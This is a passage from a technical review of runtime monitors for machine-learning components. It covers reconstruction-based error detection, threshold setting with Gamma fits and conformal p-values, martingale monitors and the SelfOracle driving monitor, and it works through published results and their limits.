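All figures refer to the Dice score. The slice position alone produced the highest correlation on both datasets, although it contains no information about the patient's anatomy. Much of nnQC's improvement therefore comes from information about what a typical slice at that position looks like. Adding the scan reduced the mean error, most clearly on the ultrasound images, so nnQC can partly distinguish a correct mask from one that is only plausible.

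The method transferred well to new data. When Marcianò and colleagues trained it on one dataset and tested it on another of the same organ, its mean error in the Dice score was 0.08 to 0.13, compared with 0.14 to 0.20 for Wang and colleagues' method.

Using the scan also makes the monitor depend on the scan's quality, so a corrupted scan could cause errors in both the component and the monitor at once. Marcianò and colleagues assume that the image encoder remains stable even when the scan is poor enough to affect the segmentation. When they added artificial noise to prostate scans, a widely used network still achieved a real Dice score of about 0.97, and nnQC's estimates stayed above 0.80. Simulated patient movement was much more harmful, reducing the network's real Dice score to about 0.07 at the highest level.

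nnQC also failed on masks that contained several organs. In one case with the liver, spleen and both kidneys, the reference mask itself was anatomically inconsistent. The researchers avoid this by training a separate model for each organ. They excluded tumours and blood vessels, whose shapes vary too much for a single manifold of good masks. The slice position can also mislead the monitor if one scan covers a whole organ and another only part of it.

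### Rebuilding an image from its label

Class-conditional reconstruction lets a monitor check a single label. The monitor rebuilds the input as if the component's label were correct, then compares the result with the actual input. If a classifier labels a handwritten 4 as a 9, a decoder that has learned to draw nines for that label should produce a 9, and the mismatch reveals the error. An ordinary autoencoder might reconstruct the 4 perfectly and miss the error, because a 4 is a normal digit.

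Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions*, attached a decoder to the classifier. They divided the classifier's last hidden layer into one group of numbers per class. The decoder receives the predicted class's group, with all the others set to 0, and reconstructs the image from it. The monitor raises an alarm if the distance between the input image and its reconstruction exceeds the 95th percentile for held-out normal images, so about 5% of normal images trigger an alarm.

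They tested the method on MNIST digits with 17 kinds of corruption, using three networks. One was a capsule network, whose units output groups of numbers that describe an object's presence and pose. The other two were ordinary convolutional networks, one with a decoder that received only the group for the predicted class and one with a decoder that received the whole layer. In each cell, the first figure is the percentage of images that the network misclassified, and the second is the percentage that it misclassified without triggering an alarm.

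| Test images | Capsule network, predicted class only | Convolutional network, predicted class only | Convolutional network, whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.6 / 0.2 | 0.7 / 0.3 | 0.6 / 0.4 |
| Gaussian blur | 10.3 / 4.1 | 6.7 / 4.2 | 8.9 / 6.4 |
| Rotation | 6.5 / 2.2 | 6.1 / 1.6 | 6.5 / 3.4 |
| Fog | 83.7 / 0.0 | 66.0 / 0.5 | 65.6 / 0.1 |
| Altered contrast | 92.0 / 0.0 | 72.0 / 32.6 | 73.4 / 49.4 |

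Across all 17 corruptions, the convolutional network made undetected errors on an average of 3.7% of images when the decoder received the whole layer and on 2.4% when it received only the predicted class. Most of this difference came from altered contrast. The capsule network averaged 0.5%.

The figures leave out alarms on corrupted images that the network classified correctly. A monitor could achieve a low rate of undetected errors by flagging every unfamiliar image, whether or not the label was wrong. On clean images, most alarms were false. Out of 10,000 clean digits, the capsule network would misclassify about 60, and the monitor would raise roughly 500 alarms, about 40 of them for misclassified digits.

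The method worked less well on photographs of house numbers because, according to Qin and colleagues, pixel distance measures visual similarity less well in colour images. Deng, Rahman and Wright (2020) tested detection on MNIST, house numbers and CIFAR-10 in *Detecting Adversarial Patches with Class Conditional Reconstruction Networks*, and also found that it tended to get worse as the images became more complex. This kind of check is weaker against inputs designed to deceive both the monitor and the classifier.

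*MixDefense* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2021) replaced the pixel distance with a learned one. Its monitor includes a generator, separate from the classifier, that rebuilds an image from its latent code and the predicted label. When the researchers gave the generator a picture of a yield sign with the label "stop", it produced a stop sign. They then trained another network to place an image close to its reconstruction under the correct label and far from its reconstructions under wrong labels.

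This check averaged more than 90% accuracy on equal mixtures of normal and deliberately altered images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a 43-class traffic-sign dataset. The complete system, which also includes a noise detector, lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 98.6% to 98.2% on MNIST, from 94.3% to 90.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 97.8% to 96.8% on traffic signs. The altered images were meant to make the classifier fail, so the results do not show how well the check detects the classifier's ordinary mistakes.

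Later methods use diffusion models for the reconstruction. In *Beyond Perceptual Distance* (2024), a diffusion model that used the predicted label detected out-of-distribution images better than one that did not. *Dual Conditioned Diffusion Models for Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2023) uses both the predicted label and features of the image, and applies the method to fetal ultrasound videos. The label helps here by keeping the reconstruction close to the normal data. Both papers test how well the methods detect unfamiliar inputs, not wrong labels.

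In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) try to detect the classifier's wrong labels directly, without reconstructing the image. Their method, CANARY, applies principal component analysis to the activations of the classifier's last hidden layer and keeps only the residual. The score is the distance from this residual to the 100th nearest residual among training images that the classifier correctly assigned to the predicted class.

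CANARY combines this score with the classifier's confidence, the highest probability it gives any class. In 382 of 385 tests on altered or unusual photographs, the combination was at least as good as confidence alone at ranking correct answers above errors. The gains were small when confidence alone already ranked answers well, at 0.08 and 0.42 percentage points of AUROC in two versions of the same network.

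Shin and Kim found that comparison with the predicted class was more robust than comparison with all the training data, which could be misleading on natural changes such as unusual photographs of familiar objects. Replacing principal component analysis with an autoencoder or a VAE changed their results by no more than 0.2 percentage points, so a curved manifold offered almost no advantage over a flat one in this setting.

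### Comparing two predictions

A monitor can also detect errors by running the component on the reconstruction. *Securing Deep Learning Models with Autoencoder based Anomaly Detection* (Kühne, März and Gühmann, 2021) passes each input through an autoencoder and runs the component on both the original and the reconstruction. The monitor raises an alarm if the two labels differ. A large reconstruction error does not trigger an alarm if the labels agree.

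This makes the monitor sensitive to changes that affect the component's output. If an autoencoder removes harmless noise from an image, the reconstruction error may be large, but the monitor accepts the image because the label stays the same. A small change in the reconstruction can cause an alarm if it changes the label.

Kühne and colleagues tested the method on MNIST with three levels of random noise. Their counts of the possible outcomes give the following rates:

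| Standard deviation of noise | Component's error rate | Share of errors flagged | Share of correct answers flagged | Error rate among accepted outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.2% | 68% | 10% | 0.8% |
| 0.2 | 3.6% | 77% | 12% | 1.0% |
| 0.3 | 9.0% | 88% | 16% | 1.4% |

At the highest noise level, the monitor still accepted 77% of images. Two conventional thresholds on the reconstruction error, both set on the training data, rejected all of them.

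The method misses an error when the component gives the same wrong answer for the input and its reconstruction. With two classes, two wrong answers always match. With ten classes, random wrong answers would match in one case out of nine, but 54% of the pairs of wrong answers matched at a noise level of 0.1, and 32% at 0.3. Mistakes tend to repeat because an untidy 4, for example, is more likely to look like a 9 than a 0 in both versions. The method is also weak when the component misclassifies a normal input, because the reconstruction is then almost identical to the original.

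Kühne and colleagues concluded that the method needs at least about six classes. They applied it to six sensor datasets and created an anomaly by reversing one channel in time. The anomaly raised the error rate among outputs the monitor accepted from 1.8% to 2.4% on a dataset with 12 classes and six channels, and from 6.9% to 53% on one with six classes and four channels.

The method has no threshold on the reconstruction error, but the size of the latent code has a similar effect, because with a narrower code, more inputs change enough to get a different label. For the sensor recordings, the researchers widened the code until the monitor accepted at least 90% of the training data and the accepted outputs were at least as accurate as the component's outputs overall.

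For numerical outputs, two predictions are rarely identical, so the monitor uses the difference between them to estimate the component's error:

estimated error = σ × |prediction from input − prediction from reconstruction|

Developers choose the scaling constant σ so that the estimates match the real errors as closely as possible on data with known answers. Unlike a raw reconstruction error, the scaled estimate is in the same units as the prediction, which makes it easier to interpret.

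Kühne and colleagues tested this on a network that predicts the temperature of a catalyst in a vehicle's exhaust system, with σ set to 1.16. On normal data, the estimated error differed from the real one by an average of 0.63 degrees. When they added noise to a temperature reading, the average difference was 0.60 degrees at the lower noise level and 0.67 at the higher. When they delayed the reading by two seconds, it rose to 1.26 degrees, and the estimates no longer followed the real errors reliably. This is probably because, as in Mittag and colleagues' lunar lander, the delayed values are still ordinary, so the autoencoder changes them little and the network makes nearly the same wrong prediction before and after the correction.

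### Robot actions and generated text

This kind of monitoring should suit robot movements, because a movement is a trajectory with a recognisable structure. A useful monitor would have to evaluate the movement together with the scene, as nnQC does with masks and scans. *Beyond Penalization* already does something similar by denoising a proposed action given the current state. However, it uses the resulting score for learning from recorded data, and a runtime monitor would need evidence that high scores predict failed movements.

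*World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026) looks for robot failures using a world model, a network that learns to predict how a robot's surroundings will change. The paper compares several signals, including the model's reconstruction error and its error in predicting the next latent code. The prediction error was the most accurate, and it identified the type of outcome an average of 1.8 to 3.5 seconds before a human observer did. These signals measure whether events develop as expected, rather than checking a planned movement before the robot carries it out.

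*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) is about networks that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. It trains a small additional model to predict failures and their type from the network's internal activity. Unlike a manifold monitor, the method requires recorded failures.

*From Input Perception to Predictive Insight* (2025) predicts a language model's errors from how probable the words of the input are. It fits a classifier to examples with known errors and does not score the generated text. None of these four works tests a runtime monitor that compares actions or text with a learned manifold of correct outputs. Such a monitor would have particular difficulty with text, because a false sentence can be as fluent and probable as a true one.

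## From score to alarm

A monitor's score ranks cases from ordinary to strange, but acting on it requires a threshold. A mean squared error of 0.06 may be ordinary for one autoencoder and extreme for another. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach observe in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) that developers often choose a threshold by intuition or by looking at plots. Developers who do this cannot say how often the monitor will flag normal cases by mistake.

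Developers can control the false-alarm rate with normal data alone, but not the miss rate, which depends on how high abnormal cases score.

### Setting the threshold

The most direct way to set a threshold is to take a percentile of the scores on normal data. Developers use normal data that they kept out of training, because an autoencoder tends to reconstruct its training data better than new data. With 10,000 held-out frames, the 99th percentile is the score that 100 of them exceed, so a threshold there should cause false alarms on about 1% of similar frames. In *Confidence-driven Weighted Retraining for Predicting Safety-Critical Failures in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Stocco and Tonella list the 95th percentile and the highest normal score as classical choices. Percentiles require no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but they cannot measure false-alarm rates too low to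 show up in the data. If the threshold is the highest of 1,000 normal scores, for example, the observed false-alarm rate is 0 whatever the real rate is.

A fitted distribution provides an estimate in that region. SelfOracle, the driving monitor by Stocco and colleagues, uses the Gamma distribution, whose density for a score *s* is proportional to

*s*^(*a* − 1) exp(−*bs*)

The Gamma distribution covers only positive values and has a long right-hand tail. For one VAE, the fit gave *a* = 15 and *b* = 392, giving an average error of 15/392, or 0.038. The threshold is 0.056 for a false-alarm rate of 5%, 0.065 for 1% and 0.076 for 0.1%. The lower the rate, the more the threshold depends on the fitted curve matching real errors in the far tail, where there are few data points to check it. Stocco and colleagues justify the Gamma distribution by treating each pixel's error as Gaussian. However, a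 sum of squared Gaussian errors has a Gamma distribution exactly only if the errors are independent and have equal variance, and errors in neighbouring pixels are rarely independent.

Conformal prediction needs no assumption about shape. Developers score *n* normal calibration cases that they did not use for training, and give each new case with score *s* a p-value:

*p* = (number of calibration scores at least as high as *s* + 1) / (*n* + 1)

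If 4 of 999 calibration scores are at least as high as the new one, *p* is 5/1,000, or 0.005. The monitor raises an alarm when *p* is no greater than a chosen level α. For a normal case, the guarantee is

P(*p* ≤ α) ≤ α

The guarantee holds because, if the new case comes from the same source as the calibration cases, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all *n* + 1 scores. With 999 calibration scores, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the highest. The added 1s count the new case in the ranking and prevent a p-value of 0. The guarantee applies to any score. A monitor that scored frames at random would still keep its false-alarm rate below α, but it would flag abnormal frames no more often than normal ones.

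The number of calibration cases limits how strict the monitor can be. With *n* calibration scores, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(*n* + 1), so a monitor with α = 0.001 and fewer than 999 scores would never raise an alarm. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) calibrates with 19 successful runs per task and sets α to 0.05. Since 1/20 is exactly 0.05, the threshold is the highest of the 19 scores.

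### Limits of the conformal guarantee

The guarantee is an average over the calibration sets the developers might have collected. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, warn that with an "unlucky" set, the false-alarm rate may be consistently higher than the developers chose. If the threshold is the highest of 19 independent calibration scores, the true false-alarm rate averages 5%, but it exceeds 10% for about one calibration set in seven. Bates and colleagues construct stricter p-values that are valid for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 95%, though using them sometimes means detecting fewer abnormal cases.

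Combining p-values from several cases is also difficult because they all depend on the same calibration set. Fisher's method, a standard test that adds up the logarithms of p-values, assumes that they are independent. Bates and colleagues calculated that, for large samples with three times as many new cases as calibration cases, a test meant to give false alarms 5% of the time would give them 20.5% of the time. *CODiT* (Kaur and Sridhar, 2022) also uses Fisher's method, for inputs that arrive in sequence, but it combines independently computed predictions from several conformal detectors.

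The method's central assumption is that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Shuffled photographs from one album meet this condition, but consecutive video frames do not, because each frame closely resembles the one before. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) distinguishes this dependence over time from a shift in the distribution, which also violates exchangeability.

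Suppose the developers collect 3,000 calibration frames from three normal drives. On a fourth normal drive, the sun is low and every frame has a higher error than all 3,000. If only whole drives are exchangeable, the fourth had a 1/4 chance of having the highest errors of the four. Treating the frames as exchangeable instead gives each new frame a p-value of 1/3,001, which greatly overstates the evidence of an anomaly. The 3,000 frames cover much less normal variation than 3,000 frames from separate drives would.

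### SelfOracle in the driving simulator

Stocco and colleagues compared four autoencoders in SelfOracle: one with a single hidden layer, one with five fully connected layers, one convolutional, and one VAE. They also tested a recurrent network (an LSTM) that predicts the current frame from earlier ones. Their baseline was the input check from DeepRoad, an earlier testing tool. This check compares a frame's features with those of stored training frames.

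SelfOracle averages the error over the last *k* frames before comparing it with the threshold, so that one odd frame does not cause an alarm. With the fitted VAE above and *k* = 10, a single frame with an error of 0.2 among average ones raises the mean to only 0.054, below the 1% threshold. Averaging also delays the alarm. If the error jumped from 0.038 to 0.08 and stayed there, the mean would not cross the threshold until the seventh frame.

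The tests used three driving networks on three tracks in the Udacity simulator. Each network drove each track once in the sunny conditions of the training data and seven times in altered ones: a day-night cycle, rain, snow, fog, and the day-night cycle combined with each kind of weather. Each of the 72 drives lasted two laps. The researchers divided the recordings into windows of 30 frames, or about three seconds. They counted a warning as successful only if it came in the window that ended 50 frames, or about four seconds, before a crash or road departure.

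The table combines the three driving networks. "Target" is the false-alarm rate for which the researchers set the threshold.

| Method | AUROC | Failures predicted, 5% target | False alarms in altered conditions, 5% target | False alarms in normal conditions, 5% target | Failures predicted, 1% target | False alarms in normal conditions, 1% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 0.924 | 77.0% | 11.9% | 4.6% | 55.9% | 0.2% |
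| Single hidden layer | 0.907 | 72.4% | 10.6% | 5.2% | 59.7% | 0.2% |
| Five layers | 0.911 | 55.9% | 6.1% | 4.5% | 11.0% | 0.9% |
| Convolutional | 0.864 | 3.6% | 0.5% | 2.2% | 0% | 0% |
| LSTM | 0.915 | 9.8% | 0.7% | 0% | 3.5% | 0% |
| DeepRoad | 0.799 | 32.7% | 9.7% | 5.4% | 20.9% | 4.0% |

The headline figure of 77% therefore comes with a false-alarm rate of about 5% in normal driving, not 1%. With three-second windows, that is nearly one false alarm a minute. At the stricter threshold, the VAE raised almost no false alarms in normal driving but missed 44% of the failures.

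The LSTM's results show how much the threshold matters. It ranked windows almost as well as the VAE did, but its Gamma fit set the threshold so high that it missed 90% of the failures and never raised a false alarm in normal driving. A lower threshold would have made better use of the ranking. For most methods, the measured false-alarm rate was close to the target, which Stocco and colleagues take as support for the Gamma distribution. However, they fitted the distribution to errors on single frames and measured false alarms on windows of smoothed errors, so the match supports the whole procedure more than the fit.

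False alarms were more common in altered conditions because light rain or fog often increased the error without causing a crash. At the 5% target, the VAE raised 1,432 alarms in these conditions, of which 405 came before a failure, so 72% were false.

The claim of warnings up to six seconds ahead also needs qualifying. The researchers tested predictions made progressively earlier before the failure and found that performance declined only slightly up to 60 frames ahead. They caution that this may be partly because the weather on the tracks was designed to worsen gradually and continuously. A sudden hazard, such as a child running into the road, gives no such warning. The autoencoders took about 3 milliseconds per prediction, so speed was not an obstacle.

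### Accumulating evidence with a martingale

Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, combine a VAE with conformal p-values. For each frame, their monitor draws *N* codes from the encoder's cloud, decodes each one, and measures the squared error between the frame and each reconstruction. It converts each error into a p-value by comparing it with scores from calibration images. (They omit the added 1s, so a p-value can be 0.)

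The monitor then combines the *N* p-values into one number:

*M* = ∫₀¹ ∏ ε *p*ₖ^(ε − 1) dε

where the product runs over *k* = 1, …, *N*. Each factor resembles the payout of a bet that the p-value will be small. With ε = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the stake by 5, while a p-value of 0.5 reduces it to 0.71. If the p-value is uniform between 0 and 1, as it should be for normal data, the payout averages exactly 1. A quantity that neither rises nor falls on average in this way is a martingale. The integral averages over all values of ε, which saves the developers from having to choose one.

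A running total accumulates the evidence from successive frames:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + log *M*ₜ₋₁ − δ)

The constant δ pulls the total back towards 0 in normal driving, and the monitor raises an alarm when *S* exceeds a threshold τ. One published setting is *N* = 10, δ = 6 and τ = 156. If all ten p-values are 0.5, log *M* is negative and *S* falls. If all ten are 0.01, log *M* is about 19, so *S* rises by about 13 per frame and passes 156 after 12 frames.

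The calculation treats the ten p-values as independent, and Cai and Koutsoukos argue that they are. But all ten reconstructions come from the same frame. If a normal frame is hard to reconstruct, all ten errors will be large together, and *M* will grow as if the evidence were ten times stronger. In their own example, the VAE reconstructed a speed-limit sign poorly during a normal drive, which lowered the p-values, and *S* rose until the car had passed the sign. The running total prevented an alarm, but its threshold came from tuning and carries no conformal guarantee.

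Cai and Koutsoukos tested the monitor on a simulated emergency braking system. A neural network used camera images to estimate the distance to a stopped car ahead, and heavy rain could make it overestimate the distance and cause a collision. They trained the VAE on 8,160 images with light rain and used another 2,040 for calibration. In 108 of the 200 test drives, the rain stayed within the range in the training data, and in the other 92 it exceeded that range.

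| Reconstructions per frame | δ and τ | False alarms | Missed drives | Average delay in frames | Median running time per frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 and 49 | 0 of 108 | 0 of 92 | 19.8 | 18.7 ms |
| 10 | 6 and 156 | 0 of 108 | 0 of 92 | 18.7 | 37.4 ms |
| 20 | 18 and 240 | 0 of 108 | 0 of 92 | 18.5 | 75.2 ms |

At 20 frames a second, the delay was just under one second, during which a car at 95 kilometres an hour travels about 25 metres. Extra reconstructions hardly shortened the delay, and with 20 of them the monitor took longer than the 50 milliseconds between frames. Two less strict settings each caused two false alarms. The researchers searched for values of δ and τ that gave a short delay, apparently on the same 200 drives, so results on new drives would probably be somewhat worse.

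Cai and Koutsoukos also tried a faster score from a network that maps normal images close to a fixed central point and measures how far each new image lands from it. Computing the score took about 2.2 milliseconds. The method yields only one p-value per frame, so the monitor combined the p-values from the last 5, 10 or 20 frames. They acknowledge that these p-values are not guaranteed to be independent. Depending on the settings, the average delay was between 12 and 21 frames, with at most two false alarms.

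### When abnormal cases are rare

Even a low false-alarm rate per frame can produce many false alarms an hour. A camera running at 30 frames a second produces 108,000 frames an hour, so a rate of 0.1% means 108 false alarms an hour if every flagged frame counts as an alarm. Flagged frames usually come in clusters, so a driver might instead experience a few longer interruptions. Developers should therefore count separate alarm events as well as flagged frames.

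The rarity of abnormal frames makes most alarms false. Let π be the share of frames that are abnormal, *d* the share of abnormal frames that the monitor detects, and *f* its false-alarm rate. The share of alarms that are real is

π*d* / (π*d* + (1 − π)*f*)

Suppose 1 frame in 10,000 is abnormal, and the monitor detects 90% of abnormal frames with a false-alarm rate of 1%. A million frames then contain 100 abnormal ones, of which the monitor flags 90. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 normal frames. Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms are real, or fewer than 1 in 100. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 11,000 at the same detection rate. In SelfOracle's altered drives, 28% of the VAE's alarms were real because failures were so common, with about 1 window in 17 coming before one.

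Some statistical methods control the share of false alarms among all alarms. The best known, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, sorts *m* p-values and finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th smallest is at most *k*α/*m*. It then flags the *k* cases with the smallest p-values. Hennhöfer and colleagues demonstrated the procedure on space-shuttle measurements with α set to 0.2. It found 99% of the anomalies, and 18% of the cases it flagged were false alarms.

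The procedure needs the whole batch at once, whereas a vehicle monitor must decide immediately. Some versions handle data that arrive one at a time, but they are more conservative. Detecting rare events also requires very small p-values. Flagging all 11 abnormal frames in an hour of video at α = 0.2 would require p-values of about 0.00002, and therefore about 49,000 calibration scores.

Confirming a low false-alarm rate takes a lot of normal data. If the true rate is *r*, the chance of seeing no false alarm in *n* independent frames is (1 − *r*)^*n*. This falls below 5% when *n* reaches about 3/*r*:

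| False-alarm rate to rule out | Independent normal frames needed without a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3,000,000 |

One false alarm during the test raises the requirement to about 4.7/*r*. Three million frames are 28 hours of video at 30 frames a second, but consecutive frames are not independent. If only one frame per second adds new information, the test would take 833 hours.

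Cai and Koutsoukos had no false alarms in 108 normal drives. Their example of a normal drive lasts seven seconds. If the others were about as long, all 108 add up to less than 13 minutes. By the same rule, having no false alarms in that time is compatible with a true rate of up to 14 an hour.

### Thresholds for a whole run

Robotics researchers have dealt with the dependence between frames by calibrating on complete runs. When a robot arm folds a towel, each attempt has a clear start and end, so researchers can treat it as one case. Attempts under the same conditions are much closer to exchangeable than consecutive frames are.

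The simplest way to set the threshold is to take the highest score from each successful calibration run and use a percentile of those maxima. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) uses the 90th percentile, so about 10% of successful runs should trigger a false alarm. This rate applies to the whole run, however many frames it contains.

A constant threshold can be too high for phases of a task when scores are normally low. If scores normally rise when the gripper closes on an object, the threshold has to exceed that peak, so the monitor may miss an anomaly while the arm is still approaching. A time-varying threshold follows the scores that are normal at each point in the task. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, compute the average score of successful runs at each moment and add a margin that can also vary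 over time. They choose the margin so that the entire score curve of a new successful run stays below the threshold with probability at least 1 − α.

Taking a separate percentile at each moment would lose this guarantee. With a 5% false-alarm rate at each of 20 independent moments, 64% of successful runs would trigger at least one alarm. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) compares all three thresholds and proves the guarantee only for the constant threshold and the band. Its alarm also requires both an unfamiliar observation and high uncertainty about the next action, because some unfamiliar observations are harmless.

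Xu and colleagues tested several scores on four simulated tasks and two real ones. Their own score, the length of a flow model's latent code for the robot's observations, did best overall. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes accepted. Random guessing would give 50%. With the best score in each setting, balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. Computing their score took at most about 0.04 seconds per time step, compared with 1.45 seconds for an earlier method that samples 256 possible actions.

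The guarantee failed on the real robots when conditions changed. Xu and colleagues crumpled the towel and put an unfamiliar spatula next to it, or gave the robot a green towel after training it with white and grey ones. With thresholds from the original conditions, most scores flagged many successful runs, and some flagged nearly all. They note that these runs were often slow or jerky and perhaps warranted an alarm. They also tried calibrating separately for each setting, but this requires successful runs in every new setting before the monitor can work there.

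*FailureSpot* (2026) applies the same kind of band to robots that follow written instructions. It calibrates the band on successful runs of familiar tasks and also evaluates it on unfamiliar ones, where exchangeability no longer holds and the guarantee does not apply. A car on a public road presents a similar problem, and its journeys also have no standard sequence of phases for a time-varying threshold to follow.

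### Drift and retraining

Even a well-calibrated threshold becomes outdated when normal conditions change, for example when leaves fall, road markings fade or camera lenses get scratched. In the Gamma example, the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate was 0.065. If camera ageing raised every normal error by 20%, that rate would rise to 6.6%.

One response is to adjust the calibration as the data change. *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (2026) gives calibration scores different weights so that the threshold can adapt when a time series is not exchangeable. *WATCH* (2025) does something similar for martingales, adapting to mild changes in the inputs and raising an alarm when changes are too extreme to adapt to. It can also detect a change in the relation between inputs and correct outputs, but this requires the correct outputs, which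 are usually unavailable in a vehicle.

Another response is to retrain the monitor on data from the field. This needs no labels, but it does require deciding which new frames are normal. Stocco and Tonella automate the decision by observing how the car drives. If the reconstruction error is above the threshold but the car stays close to the centre of its lane, their system treats the alarm as probably false and uses the frame for retraining. The permitted deviation was 1.5 metres on two tracks and 0.5 metres on the third, narrower one. As an alternative to lane position, they used the driving network's uncertainty, measured by switching off random parts of the network and recording how much its steering angle varied.

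Retraining weights each frame in proportion to its reconstruction error, so the frames the network reconstructs badly have the most influence. Stocco and Tonella tested this in the Udacity simulator with VAEs of different sizes. The table shows the results with lane position as the criterion. False alarms are frames flagged during a sunny drive, averaged over three tracks. The other columns cover warnings three seconds before failures in rain.

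| Numbers in the latent code | False alarms, before and after | Failures predicted, before and after | Share of alarms that were real, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 143 → 58 | 48% → 56% | 49% → 67% |
| 4 | 129 → 21 | 73% → 82% | 69% → 87% |
| 8 | 155 → 11 | 78% → 92% | 67% → 92% |
| 16 | 149 → 3 | 73% → 91% | 70% → 90% |

Retraining removed most of the false alarms without reducing the detection of failures. The shares of alarms that were real come from a test with many failures and would be far lower in ordinary traffic. The experiment also provides little evidence about gradual drift, because the retraining frames came from the same sunny conditions as the original data and mainly filled gaps in what the VAE had learned the first time.

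Retraining can also make the network worse on inputs it already handled well, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. An earlier version of the method duplicated the frames with false alarms and discarded some of the well-reconstructed ones. Compared with the weighted version, it removed fewer false alarms and usually caused larger changes in the errors on frames that the VAE had previously reconstructed well.

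The most serious danger is that the monitor learns to accept hazards. Suppose the car drives through 100 stretches of dense fog and stays in its lane in 99 of them. The monitor raises an alarm each time, and the system classifies 99 of the alarms as false. After retraining on those frames, the VAE reconstructs fog well, and the monitor gives no warning on the next stretch where the car leaves the road. Staying in lane on one stretch does not show that the conditions were safe. The uncertainty criterion has a similar weakness, since a driving network can have low uncertainty and still be wrong.

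Stocco and Tonella acknowledge that retraining on such frames may make the monitor less sensitive. They did not observe this in their experiments, where the retrained monitors still detected most failures, but they call for further investigation. They recommend keeping an archive of older data and list testing each retrained monitor as an open challenge. Developers could reduce this risk by excluding a fixed set of recorded hazards from all retraining and replacing the old monitor only if the new one still raises an alarm on those hazards.

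## Whether an alarm predicts a wrong output

A calibrated threshold controls how often the monitor flags normal cases, but not how often the flagged outputs are wrong. Byun and Rayadurgam called their score a trustability signal, a term that merges two questions: whether a case is unlike the training data, and whether the component's output is wrong. All four combinations of answers occur:

| | Output correct | Output wrong |
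|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | An ordinary photograph of a cat, labelled "cat" | An ordinary photograph of a frog, misclassified |
| Unfamiliar input | An extremely bright photograph of a cat, still labelled "cat" | A frog shown to a classifier that knows only cats and dogs |

The examples come from *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022), which also shows how hard it is to say where unfamiliar data begin. As the researchers brightened CIFAR-10 photographs in three steps, a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. The photographs had visibly changed after the first step, but the classifier still labelled most of them correctly.

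### An example with 10,000 outputs

Suppose a component returns 10,000 outputs. Normal inputs produce 9,500 of them, and 2% of those (190) are wrong. Inputs far from the learned manifold produce the other 500, and 30% of those (150) are wrong.

A perfect OOD detector flags exactly those 500 cases. It catches 150 of the 340 errors (44%), and the other 350 alarms fall on correct outputs. The alarm is still informative, because a flagged output is 15 times as likely to be wrong as an accepted one. The monitor reduces the error rate from 3.4% of all outputs to 2% of accepted outputs. Better OOD detection cannot reduce it further, because the detector is already perfect.

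A real monitor does worse. If it flags 80% of the unfamiliar cases and 5% of the normal ones, and its score is unrelated to errors within each group, it raises 875 alarms, and about 130 of them (15%) are for wrong outputs.

### Detecting errors instead of unfamiliar data

Guérin and colleagues argue that the purpose of a runtime monitor is to reject wrong outputs, and that OOD detection is only a stand-in for this. They define the scope of a component *f* as the set of inputs for which its output matches the correct answer:

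scope(*f*) = {*x* : *f*(*x*) = correct answer for *x*}

Two networks trained on the same data usually give wrong outputs on different inputs, so their alarms should differ too. Tests of out-of-distribution (OOD) detection don't measure this, because they label the same inputs as unfamiliar for every network.

The researchers measured the consequences in 54 settings. They paired each of three collections of normal images with nine sets of unfamiliar images, and ran every pairing with two network designs. Of the nine sets, three contained new classes, three had altered brightness, blur or resolution, and three contained deliberate attacks. The researchers knew which images were unfamiliar, so they could simulate a perfect OOD detector and count how many of the classifier's errors it caught.

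Even with new classes, where every output is wrong by definition, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of all errors in most settings. It missed a larger share with altered images and attacks, where many of its alarms were for correct outputs. These shares depend on how many unfamiliar images a test contains. If half of the 10,000 inputs in the example were unfamiliar, the perfect detector would catch 1,500 of 1,600 errors, or 94% instead of 44%. A benchmark with many unfamiliar images can therefore make a monitor seem to catch a much larger share of errors than it would in ordinary use.

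Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors. The monitors ranked differently at detecting unfamiliar data than at detecting errors, so the monitor that scores best on an OOD benchmark may not be the best at catching errors. None of the six used an autoencoder, but the result for the perfect detector applies to any monitor that only detects unfamiliar data.

A related problem is that classifiers also make errors on their training data. One of the classifiers mislabelled 127 of its 50,000 training images. When the researchers left such images out while fitting a monitor of the network's activations, the average share of errors it caught rose from 75% to 77%, and the share of alarms that were correct hardly changed. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) likewise evaluates monitors only by whether they reject wrong predictions and accept right ones.

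One reply is that no evidence supports an output obtained outside the tested conditions, even when the output is correct. The example stipulates the 30% error rate, but real developers might have measured only the 2% rate on normal data and have no figure for the rest. By this standard, the 350 alarms on correct outputs are justified, just as an engineer is right to keep a 15-tonne lorry off a bridge tested for 10 tonnes.

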